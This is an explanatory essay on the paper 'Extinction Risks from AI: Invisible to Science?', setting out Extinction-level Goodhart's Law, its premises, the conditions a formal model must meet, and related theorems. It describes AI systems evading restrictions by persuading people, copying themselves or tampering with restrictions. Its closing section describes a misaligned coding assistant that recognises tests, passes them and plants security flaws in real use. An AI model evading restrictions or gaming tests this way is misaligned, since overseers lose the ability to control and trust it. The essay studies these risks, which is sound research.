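# "Extinction Risks from AI: Invisible to Science?" and the limits of evidence-based policy

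## The hypothesis and the argument the paper examines

*Extinction Risks from AI: Invisible to Science?* is a 2024 philosophy paper about how anyone could test the claim that artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity. Vojtěch Kovařík, Chris van Merwijk and Ida Mattsson wrote it at Carnegie Mellon University. Quite a few people doubt the claim because nobody has given a rigorous account of how the extinction would happen. Kovařík, van Merwijk and Mattsson ask what a formal model (a simplified, precisely defined description of a situation, such as a game, a simulated world or a set of equations) would need to contain before it could help decide whether the claim is true. They remain agnostic about the claim and do not try to explain how the extinction would happen.

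The authors submitted the paper to arXiv, an online archive of research papers, on 2 February 2024. It was still "on hold" three weeks later, and Kovařík (2024) joked in the forum post *Extinction Risks from AI* that, given the title, the delay must have some deeper meaning. The paper appeared in March. It contains no mathematics, though Kovařík's background is in mathematics and game theory, according to the VojtaKovarik profile on the forum LessWrong. Kovařík also published an accompanying series of posts, *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart*. The authors had more mathematical writing on the topic, but apart from one post in the series, most of it was not yet ready to share. Kovařík called even this writing "pseudo-math" because it relies on notions, such as "optimisation power", that nobody has yet defined properly.

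### Goodhart's law

The paper's central hypothesis is an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975, but it also applies to hospitals. In 2002 the UK government set a target for 90% of emergency department patients to leave for home or a ward within four hours of arriving. By 2005 the figure was 98%. The review *Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care* recounts that hospitals put a lot of money and attention into meeting the target, and that critics complained of gaming, cheating and unreliable data. Patients did get through faster, but research summarised in *National targets, process transformation and local consequences in an NHS emergency department* found that their clinical outcomes did not consistently improve.

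The harm from optimizing a measure in place of a goal depends on how strongly the measure is optimized. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, give this as the reason the law matters so much for AI. In one of the mechanisms they describe, people observe that a measure tracks a goal under ordinary conditions, then drive the measure to an extreme value, where conditions are so different that the old relationship no longer holds.

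Pushing hard on a measure does not always harm the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the result depends on how often the gap between measure and goal takes extreme values. Let the measure be M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ the error, and keep only the cases where M exceeds a high threshold m. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out what happens to G when goal and error may depend on each other. If both follow a bell curve, with variances a and b (a being the larger) and covariance c, the expected value of G is roughly m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). With a = 3, b = 1 and c = 0, that is three quarters of m. In this case, which they call benign, the expected value of G keeps rising with the threshold, even though the correlation between M and G among the remaining cases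 falls toward zero.

They also give a case where very large errors are fairly common and tend to go with low values of the goal. There the expected goal sinks towards zero, its lowest possible value, and for one setting of their parameters each doubling of m cuts it to about a quarter. So Goodhart's law in its ordinary form leaves the size of the damage open, and an extinction-level version needs an argument of its own. (El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the law "weak" when over-optimising is merely useless and "strong" when it does harm. The word "weak" has an unrelated meaning in everything that follows.)

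### Three versions of the hypothesis

The authors call their hypothesis Extinction-level Goodhart's Law. It states that virtually any goal specification leads to human extinction when pursued to the extreme. A goal specification is any attempt to tell an AI system what to aim for, in writing or indirectly through feedback. Extinction means that literally everyone dies. One commenter on Kovařík's announcement found this an odd outcome to study, since it could depend on questions as hard to assess as whether aliens would pay an AI system to keep human minds around. Kovařík replied that the choice makes little difference to the analysis. The scenario being considered is a single misaligned system taking over and acting unchecked. A threshold such as a billion deaths would also include disasters after which people regain control, and "existential risk" would include futures where humanity survives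 and does terrible things.

*Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* (Kovařík and Mattsson, 2024) separates three claims that people tend to conflate. In the case of bridges, the weak version is that every bridge has some load that would collapse it, which hardly anyone would dispute. The uniform version is that a single load would collapse every bridge. The quantitative version specifies which load would collapse which bridge, and only this version would help a driver decide whether to take a lorry across.

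In symbols, with G now standing for a goal specification and O for an amount of optimisation power:

Weak: (∀G) (∃O): Optimise(G, O) ⇝ extinction

Uniform: (∃O) (∀G): Optimise(G, O) ⇝ extinction

Here ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there exists", the arrow means "leads to", and G ranges over all goals apart from some exceptions. In the weak version, for each of these goals there is some amount of optimisation at which pursuing it leads to extinction, though the amount may differ from goal to goal. In the uniform version, there is a single amount at which pursuing any of these goals leads to extinction.

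The weak and uniform versions are closer than they look. Suppose there are only three possible goals, which become deadly at 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000 units of optimisation and stay deadly above that. Then 1,000,000 units are deadly for all three, so the uniform version follows from the weak one. It fails to follow only if the thresholds rise without limit. But the figure of 1,000,000 is no help to someone about to pursue the first goal with 50 units, so Kovařík and Mattsson think the quantitative version is the one worth finding. They don't supply it, but they list what it should settle for a given goal: how much optimisation it takes before more starts to hurt, before the result is worse than if nobody had optimised at all, and before everyone dies. If these amounts are far apart, people would get warnings and could stop, improve the goal and carry on, but if they are close together, people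 might get no further warning between the first sign of trouble and extinction.

Kovařík has also tried to define "pursued to the extreme". A goal ranks possible outcomes from worse to better. The law covers a goal if nobody is left alive in any outcome ranked at or above a certain outcome. The weak version is then the claim that the set of such goals is large, though "large" has yet to be defined.

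From here on, "the hypothesis" means the weak version unless stated otherwise. The paper uses this version because people who disagree about AI risk might all accept it. *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart* words it informally as "if you optimise an imperfectly aligned goal sufficiently hard, you die". A sceptic can accept this and still expect that level of optimisation to stay out of reach for ever. Alternatively, developers might give AI systems goals that do not call for unlimited optimisation, such as following a rule, or they might correct the goal in rounds, which might be enough in practice.

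The last two replies work less well in the limit than in practice. Training on human feedback, if it goes on long enough, amounts to maximising human approval, which is itself a goal specification. A rule has a similar weakness if developers select hard for systems that break it as rarely as possible, because they are then optimising for the fewest violations.

The words "virtually any" allow for two kinds of exception. The first is trivial goals, such as "shut down now" or a goal that counts every course of action as equally good, which give an AI system nothing to work towards. The second is a complete and correct specification of human values, including their quirks and inconsistencies. Kovařík expects that such a specification is possible with enough effort, but that the effort needed may be far more than anyone can put in. Kovařík tentatively suggests that the law might apply to every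 non-trivial goal that humanity could write down if the whole Earth made this its main priority for five years.

### The argument, premise by premise

The paper takes up one argument for the weak version, with four premises labelled A1 to A4.

Premise A1 is that attempts to specify human values will be imperfect. The reason given is that the things people care about are high-level abstractions that are hard to ground in fundamental physics or capture formally. For example, if developers trained an AI system to maximise the number of smiling humans, filling the solar system with microscopic pictures of smiling humans would satisfy the specification even better than the outcome they intended.

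A2 is that a misspecified goal will, in the absence of additional constraints, create incentives to disrupt the environment. Almost anything in the environment can serve as a resource once someone modifies it or takes it apart. Tiny pictures of smiles are harmless in themselves, but making as many as possible takes matter and energy, which the Earth can supply. The incentive is instrumental, meaning that the disruption is a means to the goal rather than part of it. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had made familiar the general idea that very different goals call for the same means, which is known as instrumental convergence.

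A3 is the premise that such disruption, taken to the extreme, results in extinction, because people depend on their environment to live. People would also object to much disruption that they could survive, and a system that expects opposition may do best by removing its opponents first. The authors compare this with executing a criminal, which takes fewer resources than jailing one. A system that preferred jail would already have absorbed a good part of human values, and A1 is the premise that this is hard to achieve.

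The obvious remaining remedy is to restrict what the system can do. A4 is that restrictions will, by default, fail against a sufficiently powerful agent, because the real world offers so many ways around them. The paper considers four. The agent could act through other people or institutions (A4.1). It could act through tools or further agents that it builds (A4.2). It could interfere with the restriction itself, which is also part of the physical world (A4.3). Or it could do something its designers never thought of, since they understand the world incompletely (A4.4). Loopholes in the wording of a restriction fall under A1, because they are failures of specification.

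The logical form is:

A1 and A2 and A3 and (A4.1 or A4.2 or A4.3 or A4.4)

A critic can refute the argument by refuting any one of A1, A2 or A3. To refute A4, the critic has to rule out all four of its routes. Refuting the argument would not refute the hypothesis, since someone might find another argument for it. Because the argument depends on every premise, "Extinction Risks from AI: Invisible to Science?" later requires that a formal model be able to represent each premise before anyone uses it to test whether that premise holds.

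A3 is close to a truism because it includes the phrase "taken to the extreme". The argument depends more on A2, which applies to misspecified goals in general and doesn't indicate how large the misspecification must be. The benign cases of Majka and El-Mhamdi show that an imperfect measure can keep serving its goal however strongly one optimizes for it. Those cases concern random variables and have no environment to dismantle, so they don't refute A2, but they do show that it needs a justification other than Goodhart's law. A4 uses the phrase "sufficiently powerful", which leaves the quantity open just as the weak version does, so the argument establishes at most the weak version.

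In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) make a similar argument and do assert its conclusion. They add a step that A1 lacks, arguing that even a perfect specification would not end up intact inside the AI system, because limits on the system's size, training data and computing time each leave an error between the objective and what training produces. They then use Goodhart's law and instrumental convergence to argue that this error leads to an irreversible loss of control, and they call for a limit on optimisation because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Their argument depends heavily on whether the harmful form of Goodhart's law is the usual one. They call it a "plausible default", because the error can grow in any direction the goal fails to constrain, but concede that the relevant distribution is inaccessible. Kovařík, van Merwijk and Mattsson would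 treat that step as still untested.

### What the paper leaves out

The argument is about accidents, in which developers unintentionally build or deploy a misaligned AI system that acts on its own. It doesn't cover misuse, where people deliberately use AI to cause harm, or structural risks, such as a world that becomes steadily more chaotic until nobody can steer it anywhere good. The authors expect that a similar analysis of structural risks would face some of the same difficulties, but they don't carry it out. They also leave open whether arbitrarily powerful optimisation is achievable. If it isn't, the weak version implies nothing about what will actually happen.

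The paper does not estimate the probability of extinction or argue that extinction is likely. Its examples of rogue behaviour illustrate the premises, and it leaves open whether they are realistic. Readers who know the subject from the news may expect a probability. In September 2026 a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew over 110 million views, and Axios (2026), in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, reported that leading researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher. Kovařík's own posts are less detached than the paper. The list of hoped-for uses in *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart* begins with advocacy, because the findings could answer people who dismiss the risk for lack of a rigorous model.

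"Extinction Risks from AI: Invisible to Science?" raises the possibility that the risk is invisible to existing scientific methods, but does not prove it. The argument assumes, without proof, that any formal model rich enough to be informative will be too complex to analyse. The paper also suggests that researchers might get around this problem by splitting the question into smaller parts and studying each separately.

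## How to test whether a formal model can inform the question

*Extinction Risks from AI* offers a procedure for ruling out formal models that can't inform the question, but does not build a formal model of the risk itself. The procedure is to choose one argument for the hypothesis, break it into premises, identify what a formal model must contain to represent each premise, and discard any model that lacks one of these things. These requirements are necessary but not sufficient, so a model that meets them all may still be useless.

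### The rocket that misses the Moon

"Extinction Risks from AI: Invisible to Science?" introduces the method with an invented dispute. Alice has built a rocket and is sure it will land on the Moon. Bob thinks it will miss, because it points directly at where the Moon is now and is too slow to get there before the Moon moves. They agree to settle the dispute with a formal model, but a realistic one might require differential calculus, which neither of them understands.

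Fortunately, they only need to evaluate Bob's argument, and a crude formal model can be enough for that. The model must represent the direction of the Moon and the direction in which the rocket points, because the first premise is about those. It must also let the Moon's position change over time and include how long the rocket takes to reach the place where the Moon used to be.

A diagram with a stationary Moon fails the second condition, so Alice and Bob can discard it. A flat diagram in which the Moon slides above the Earth meets all three. It ignores gravity and the third dimension, but neither matters for Bob's argument. It is still uninformative, because it omits the Moon's diameter. If the Moon shifts by 1,000 km before the rocket arrives, a rocket aimed at its original centre will still hit a Moon 3,500 km across but miss a much smaller one. Checking the three conditions does not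 expose this omission directly, but it makes the omission easier to notice.

Even a perfect evaluation of Bob's argument would not fully answer the original question, because the rocket might explode on launch or reach the Moon for a reason neither of them has considered.

### From premises to conditions

Each premise of the extinction argument comes with a reason, and the authors derive a condition from each reason.

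**NC1** requires that the things people care about not be basic building blocks of the formal model, on the premise that human values are too abstract to specify perfectly. If an AI system in the model chooses between two actions labelled "help" and "harm", one word is enough to specify what people want, so the model leaves out the difficulty. A much richer model can fail in the same way. "Extinction Risks from AI: Invisible to Science?" gives the example of a simulation of the world that is perfect except that its humans care only about the value of one variable.

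**NC2** comes from the premise that a misspecified goal creates incentives to take the environment apart, so virtually everything in the formal model must be open to alteration or dismantling. Gather Town, an online venue for virtual conferences, has many parts, but they are inert. "Extinction Risks from AI: Invisible to Science?" also describes a copy of the Earth inside the shooting game Doom, with a real person controlling each character. The players' wants are hard to define, and an AI system could talk them into acting for it, but it could not dismantle the scenery.

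**NC3** requires the model to have outcomes that represent human extinction. A formal model contains no living people, so the modeller has to stipulate which states count as extinction. This can be as simple as declaring that humanity dies if the agent steps on a certain square. A crash in the boat-racing game Coast Runners doesn't meet the condition, because it might represent the death of the boat's captain but not the extinction of humanity.

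**NC4** comes from the premise that restrictions on a powerful agent will fail by default. The formal model needs at least one of four features, which match the four routes around a restriction:

- NC4.1: other agents or powerful optimisation processes that react flexibly to what the agent does. The characters in the life-simulation game The Sims are too inflexible to count.
- NC4.2: the possibility of the agent copying itself, as programs do in the game Core War, where they compete for control of a virtual computer.
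- NC4.3: restrictions that exist entirely inside the environment, where the agent could tamper with them.
- NC4.4: dynamics that the agent's designer did not know about.

A formal model needs only one of these features to meet NC4, but one is not enough to refute the premise. If a restriction holds in a model where copying is the only possible escape, the agent might still get around it in the real world by persuading someone to help. A model with only one feature can therefore support the premise much more easily than refute it.

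Two further conditions apply to every argument. One is **NC0**, which requires that someone designed or chose the formal model mainly as a reasonably accurate picture of the thing under study. A model can meet this condition even if it turns out to be quite inaccurate. Without NC0, it would be easy to "prove" the hypothesis by declaring that every state of some game represents the Earth exploding. Because NC0 is about how someone arrived at the model, a lucky guess fails it. The paper's example is a world just like ours except that advanced agentic AI is impossible to build. Nobody knows that this is true of our world, so assuming it would fail NC0 even if it turned out to be correct.

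An environment meets **Condition FS** if an outstanding team of experts could find near-optimal strategies for the goals of interest and prove that they are near-optimal. Some variants of poker meet it, but a simulation of the real world running on Newtonian physics does not. FS matters because the hypothesis concerns goals pursued to the extreme, and proving anything about that extreme requires some knowledge of what the best strategies do. Experiments don't require this, because researchers can put an AI system into an environment that nobody can solve and record what happens. "Extinction Risks from AI: Invisible to Science?" therefore treats an environment that fails only FS as a possible testbed. Such an experiment shows what that system did with the optimisation it had, but not what a stronger one would do.

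### The conditions applied to familiar examples

The table covers several of the paper's examples. A gridworld is a toy environment of squares in which an agent moves, for instance avoiding squares that contain lava. Coast Runners is a game that became well known because an AI system that was supposed to race learned to circle endlessly, collecting points. Minecraft is a building game with a world of blocks, and the example is a hypothetical model of the Earth inside it. A dagger (†) marks a verdict that the paper does not state for that example but that seems to follow from its definitions.

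| Example | NC0 | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 | NC4 | FS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gridworld | Fails† | Fails | Fails† | Passes if a square stands for extinction | Fails† | Passes† |
| Chess, as a study of the game | Passes | Fails† | Fails† | Fails | Passes† (NC4.1) | Doubtful† |
| Chess, as a metaphor for war | Fails | Fails† | Fails† | Fails† | Passes† (NC4.1) | Doubtful† |
| Coast Runners | Fails† | Partly† | Fails† | Fails | Partly (NC4.4) | Doubtful† |
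| The Earth in Minecraft | Fails† | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Perfect simulation of the world | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Some of these verdicts are fragile. Chess passes NC4.1 only because an opponent reacts to the agent's moves, even though the agent cannot get that opponent to do anything outside the rules. The Minecraft Earth, as described, fails NC4, but "Extinction Risks from AI: Invisible to Science?" also notes that almost any game can meet NC4.1 if one assumes that something like real humans control the other characters. Coast Runners gets partial credit on NC1 because the score is a quantity in the game but "race well" is not.

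### A theorem about goals that leave something out

The examples so far are games and thought experiments. The same test also applies to theorems that mathematicians and computer scientists have proved about misspecified goals.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021; NeurIPS 2020) considers a person who cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources. The person gives a robot a goal that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot optimises that goal indefinitely.

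Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16, and none can fall below zero. If the system's goal includes only the first two, it shifts resources towards them. Utility first rises to 20, when all four are at 5, then falls to about 14.1, when the first two are at 7.07 and the others are at zero.

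In general, if the robot settles into a final state, every attribute missing from its goal will be at its minimum. If one were not, the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources for an attribute that is in its goal.

This need not be a disaster, and their main theorem gives the condition under which it is. For any level of utility, however low, optimising any incomplete goal will eventually drive utility to that level or below, as long as an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. This guarantee holds if and only if, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states that are at least that good is compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. The condition fails if two attributes take the same resources to provide and people will always accept one unit of the first for one unit of the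 second, because the robot could then swap them for ever without making anyone worse off.

The theorem clearly fails NC1, because the attributes people care about are the coordinates of the formal model. It fails NC3 as it stands, since very low utility is not extinction, though one could stipulate that some attribute represents human survival. It technically passes NC2, because the robot can deplete everything there is. But the theorem assumes that lowering one attribute always frees resources for another, which is close to the premise NC2 is meant to help test. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) complained that such assumptions "are doing a lot of work" and that the setting seemed more general than it was.

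The model also fails NC4, and the paper's remedies show why that matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a person can get steady improvement by regularly updating the goal, provided the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world too quickly. The person can also switch the robot off, and in the formal model the robot always obeys because the switch lies outside the world it can affect. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that a real system must not hinder the person's ability to adjust the goal. Their other remedy is to hold every unmentioned attribute constant. Another reviewer objected that a robot would then have to keep cutting a growing tree to keep it at the same height.

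The theorem is a borderline case on NC0, since it is an attempt to capture how designers leave things out. It meets the purpose of FS, because the result covers the limit of optimisation for every incomplete goal. The mechanism is that when omitted things compete for resources with the things a goal mentions, the omitted things suffer, whichever optimisation algorithm the robot uses. Omission may not be necessary for catastrophe, since *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives a condition under which some goals are catastrophic despite depending on every attribute. It also mentions a 2026 critique by Neth, who found the original result insightful but limited in the kinds of goal it considers.

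### A theorem about the tail of the error

El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied a different kind of mistake, the error ξ in M = G + ξ. They compared error distributions with different tails, the parts that cover extreme values. Suppose G is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and is independent of the error. If the error follows an exponential distribution, selecting harder on M raises G until it levels off. If the error follows a power law, which has a much heavier tail, G rises at first and then falls back to its average without selection.

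The reason is that a power law tends to overshoot. Let the probability density of an error of size x fall off as 1/x^β. Among options whose measure exceeds a high threshold m, those with true value g have an average measure of

m + (m − g)/(β − 2)

With m = 10 and β = 4, this is 15 for worthless options (g = 0) and 14.5 for the best ones (g = 1). Worthless options need a larger error to pass the threshold, and the larger the error needed, the further they overshoot. So among the top scorers, a higher score now suggests a worse option.

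When the goal and the error both follow power laws, the correlation between M and G among the top scorers depends on which has the heavier tail. It approaches 1 if the goal's tail is heavier and turns negative if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case in which the error's tail is heavier at lower values of G. The average of G then falls without limit, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of G.

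A simulated recommender system, whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is, illustrates the danger of optimizing an imperfect measure. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. The algorithm that was best for the true goal scored 56,539 on that goal, while the one that was best on the measure scored 986 on it. The researchers don't regard this as compelling evidence about real systems.

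The 2025 extension by Majka and El-Mhamdi complicates the lesson about tails by showing that the relation between error and goal also matters. In their harmful case, where the two depend on each other, the average goal shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where m is the threshold and a larger b means a lighter tail. A lighter tail therefore makes the average goal shrink faster. Each doubling of the threshold cuts it to a quarter if b = 3 and to a sixteenth if b = 5.

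These theorems fail NC1 through NC4. They represent the true goal as a number attached to each option, and they include no environment to dismantle, nobody who could go extinct and no restriction to evade. "Optimisation" means discarding options below a threshold. It is doubtful whether the theorems meet NC0, since El-Mhamdi and Hoang chose the distributions largely because they could analyse them. The theorems do meet FS in the cases that were solved, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang could not analyse even a fairly modest variation, with log-normally distributed error, and had to calculate it numerically.

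The theorems are still useful for assessing the argument that a measure is safe because it has tracked the goal so far. El-Mhamdi and Hoang roughly estimate that, with heavy-tailed errors, a correlation of 0.99 does not justify selecting more narrowly than the top 14%, and that selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The theorems do not show that a measure's failure would lead to extinction. Maier and colleagues, whose argument about loss of control relies on the theorems, acknowledge that the proofs cover only specific families of distributions.

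### A newer theorem about catastrophe

The closest recent result to the hypothesis itself comes from Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed goal defined over outcomes. They prove a lower bound on how much information about the designer's preferences the goal must contain if the agent is to avoid catastrophe:

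information ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. D compares the lowest acceptable value with the value of optimising an arbitrary goal, and it grows as the second value approaches zero. If these values are 0.5 and 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the bound is then 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which developers could easily supply. If p is one in a trillion, the bound is about 290 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be prohibitive, but the theorem doesn't provide the numbers needed to settle this.

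The result comes closer to the spirit of NC1 than the others because it measures how hard a goal is to specify. But it still assigns a value directly to each outcome, and the basic version assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version allows for clusters of outcomes that share a value. Catastrophe means performance below a threshold, so NC3 fails as well. NC2 requires parts that can be dismantled, and the outcomes have none. The paper's remedy is to limit the agent's capabilities from outside the environment, so NC4.3 fails in the same way as with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's off switch.

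The proof also suggests that FS is stricter than it needs to be. Marklund and colleagues prove a result about what the optimal policy achieves without finding that policy for any particular environment. A bound on what the best strategies achieve is sometimes enough for a rigorous theoretical argument, although *Extinction Risks from AI* treats failing FS as ruling such arguments out.

### Where the method goes wrong

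The conditions depend on how the argument is worded. If Bob had claimed only that "the rocket will miss because the Moon moves", the only obvious condition would have been a Moon that can move. The conditions about the rocket's direction and travel time appeared when he spelled the argument out. Likewise, someone who states the case for extinction differently may get a different list, so a formal model that fails the authors' conditions is ruled out only as a test of their version of the argument. They expect their conditions to apply to a range of similar arguments, but they don't demonstrate it.

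The method also assumes what Kovařík calls "straightforward evaluation", which means building a formal model of the dynamics the argument describes, entering the relevant data and checking the result. There are other ways to assess an argument. If Alice's rocket lands on the Moon, we know without a formal model that Bob's argument contains a mistake. One can also rewrite an argument before testing it, perhaps into parts that require less of a model. So calling a formal model "uninformative" always means that it is uninformative when used in this direct way. Kovařík was unsure about the term "straightforward evaluation" and invited better ones.

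A subtler mistake is to change the interpretation of a formal model partway through an argument. Chess is an accurate formal model of two people playing chess, but under that interpretation nobody dies. If we instead interpret it as a metaphor for a medieval war, people die, but the model is not meant to be accurate. Someone who claims both accuracy and deaths is treating two formal models as one because they use the same game.

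We can make the same mistake with the theorems. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's four attributes describe a recommender system passably, and the worst outcome there is a bad website. If we rename one attribute "human survival", the same algebra yields extinction, but renaming it provides no evidence that survival trades off against the other attributes in the way the equations assume.

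## What a lack of proof or experiment does and does not show

No formal model discussed so far meets NC0 to NC4 and is also simple enough to solve. The conclusion of *Extinction Risks from AI* builds an inference on this difficulty:

1. Each condition seems to make a formal model more complex.
2. A formal model that meets all of them may therefore be too complex for rigorous analysis.
3. The alternative is to experiment, which may require building increasingly powerful AI systems.
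4. So existing scientific methods might miss the risk even if it is real.

Every step contains a "seems" or a "may", and the authors call the second one an assumption.

### Do the conditions really add up to intractability?

The authors support the first two steps mainly with examples. They describe several environments to show that none of the conditions is redundant, and remark that none of these environments meets condition FS. This is weak support because they chose the examples for a different purpose and deliberately made them contrived. *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart* says the conditions seem to "put a lower bound on the model's complexity". Neither the posts nor the paper proves such a bound or specifies how to measure complexity.

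Some of the conditions are easy to meet. One square that stands for extinction is enough for NC3, and an extra action that gives the agent a second character is enough for NC4.2. One rule that the agent's designer doesn't know about partly meets NC4.4. Most of the difficulty seems to come from NC1 and NC2, which together require a world where what humans want is hard to define and where the agent can take almost everything apart.

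The second step also depends on what "complex" means. A formal model can be short and still defy analysis. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, has rules that fit in a few lines, and some of its patterns copy themselves. Yet no general procedure can predict what an arbitrary pattern will eventually do. A complicated model can also allow proofs. Marklund and colleagues, for example, proved their bound without solving any particular environment. Nobody has shown that the conditions force the kind of complexity that blocks proofs, which the second step requires.

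Kovařík came to suspect this difficulty after failing to find a suitable formal model for studying a proposed method of aligning AI systems. Kovařík kept finding models in which the method worked but ordinary training on human feedback would have worked just as well. These models were too simple to contain the problem the method was supposed to solve, and richer ones were too complicated to analyse. A few contained the problem and could still be analysed, but only because they were unrealistic. Kovařík is not fully convinced that this pattern reflects something fundamental.

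### Kovařík's stronger conjecture

The posts also make a bolder claim, which *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart* summarises as the conjecture that the hypothesis is false, with some caveats, in any environment simple enough to analyse formally. The main caveat is that the environment must be a reasonably accurate picture of reality. On this view, simple formal models are worse than no result, because they would give a reassuring result whether or not the real world is safe.

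To state the conjecture, Kovařík needs a way to say that humanity goes extinct in a formal model that contains no humans. One could simply declare some states to be "extinction", but that hides the difficulty. Kovařík instead uses an interpretation mapping:

φ: Ω → Ω′

Here Ω is the set of states in the formal model, Ω′ is the set of states of the real world, and φ maps each model state to a real-world state. A state ω counts as extinction if everyone on Earth is dead in φ(ω). Nobody can write out Ω′, so in practice φ is a description in words, which people refine when the details affect the answer to a question. For example, we might read the number n as "there are n apples in the box", and later add that the box breaks at 200.

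The mapping depends only on the current state, which is a limitation. A superintelligent AI system that could do nothing except play legal moves in the board game Go might still spell out messages to its opponent over many moves and gain power by persuasion. No single board position would capture this, so the formal model would have to treat whole histories of play as its states, which would make it much harder to analyse.

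The reasoning behind the conjecture is that anyone who puts extinction into a formal model has to specify which states count as extinction. The agent's designer can then copy that specification into the goal and attach a huge penalty to it. For example, if stepping on a red square kills everyone, the designer can penalise stepping on it.

The same trick works on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender system, whose goal omitted two of the four things people cared about. Kovařík proposes having the system maximise whichever of the four is currently lowest. That would bring them all to 5, the best outcome the resources allow.

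This remedy uses the complete list of attributes, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume the designer lacks. Kovařík accepts that the problem they describe may be real, but argues that people who lived inside their formal model and could read its definition would find the problem easy to solve, whereas we have no such definition of our own world.

Nobody has defined how "large" the set of deadly goals must be in the hypothesis, which leaves the conjecture unclear too. One easily written safe goal doesn't show that most goals are safe, so the argument works only if "large" means something like "hard to avoid when writing a goal".

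On that reading, it is easy to build a formal model where the hypothesis is true. Kovařík's example has infinite sequences of digits as its states. One randomly chosen sequence stands for utopia and every other for extinction, so a safe goal would take infinitely long to write. But this example is not meant to be accurate and fails NC0. Marklund and colleagues' theorem about how much information a safe goal needs is a more serious challenge. It counts as a counterexample only if their setting is accurate enough and their "catastrophe" can stand for extinction.

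### How much should silence count?

Some people argue that if the risk were real, someone would have rigorously demonstrated it by now. The strength of this argument depends on how likely such a demonstration would be if the risk were real. The following numbers are only illustrative and do not come from the paper.

Suppose someone puts the probability that the risk is real at 10%, and suppose that convincing evidence never appears if it is unreal. Let d be the probability that science would have found convincing evidence of a real risk. If science finds nothing, the new estimate is

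0.1 × (1 − d) / [0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9]

If d is 90%, this is 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1%. If d is 5%, it is 0.095/0.995, or about 9.5%. The same lack of evidence therefore greatly reduces the initial 10% probability when d is high, but barely changes it when d is low.

Suppose someone assumed that d was 90%, then reads the paper and decides that 5% is more realistic. Their estimate should go from 1.1% back up to 9.5%. This increase only corrects their earlier overreaction, although it can look as if the paper supplied evidence for the risk. No value of d takes the estimate above the original 10%. Invisibility is not evidence that the risk is real. If the risk would be completely invisible (d = 0), finding nothing leaves the estimate at 10%, because a world without the risk would look the same.

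The paper gives a reason to think that d may be low, but doesn't estimate it. Someone who thinks d is equally likely to be 90% or 5% should use the average, 47.5%, which gives a final probability of about 5.5%.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, puts much more weight on the lack of observed evidence. He disputes the argument that AI systems will improve themselves at a runaway pace, become superintelligent and turn out to be lethally misaligned. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the first of these steps in 1965. El Louadi writes that sixty years later nobody has observed any of them, and that this "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism" about extinction in the near term.

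This argument depends on a high d, and for most of the sixty years d must have been close to zero. No machine of 1975 or 1995 could have redesigned itself, so the fact that none did is very weak evidence. The years 2023 to 2025 provide better evidence. El Louadi points out that AI systems improved smoothly with computing power in this period, with no sudden acceleration, and reports that annual research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. The comparison of spending with MMLU gains is weaker evidence than it looks, because scores cannot exceed 100% and gains must shrink as scores approach that limit.

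El Louadi concedes that the data stop in 2025 and don't rule out later acceleration. The finding therefore can't be extended to the end of 2026.

### Experiments that may not reveal much

The third step of the inference concerns experiments. Nobody should test the hypothesis directly unless they are already confident that it is false. *Extinction Risks from AI* adds that gathering less direct evidence typically also requires powerful AI systems, and that building them increases the risk if there is one.

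This is a good reason to hesitate over the experiments, but it doesn't show that they would reveal nothing. Companies are also building more powerful AI systems for their own reasons, which will produce some of the evidence even if no scientist runs the experiments. "Invisible" is therefore too strong a word for this half of the inference, because the danger might be visible, though only to people who have already built something dangerous.

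An AI system may also behave differently in tests than in use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem with game theory. In its example, a developer thinks it equally likely that a coding assistant is aligned or misaligned, and expects a misaligned one to plant a security flaw in 1% of its tasks. If the assistant passes 1,000 tests, the odds that it is misaligned fall below 1 in 20,000.

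That calculation assumes that a misaligned assistant would fail tests at random. But suppose it can recognise tests and its goal depends only on what happens in real use. It will then pass every test, so d in the earlier illustration is zero, and the odds remain 50:50 after 1,000 tests or a million.

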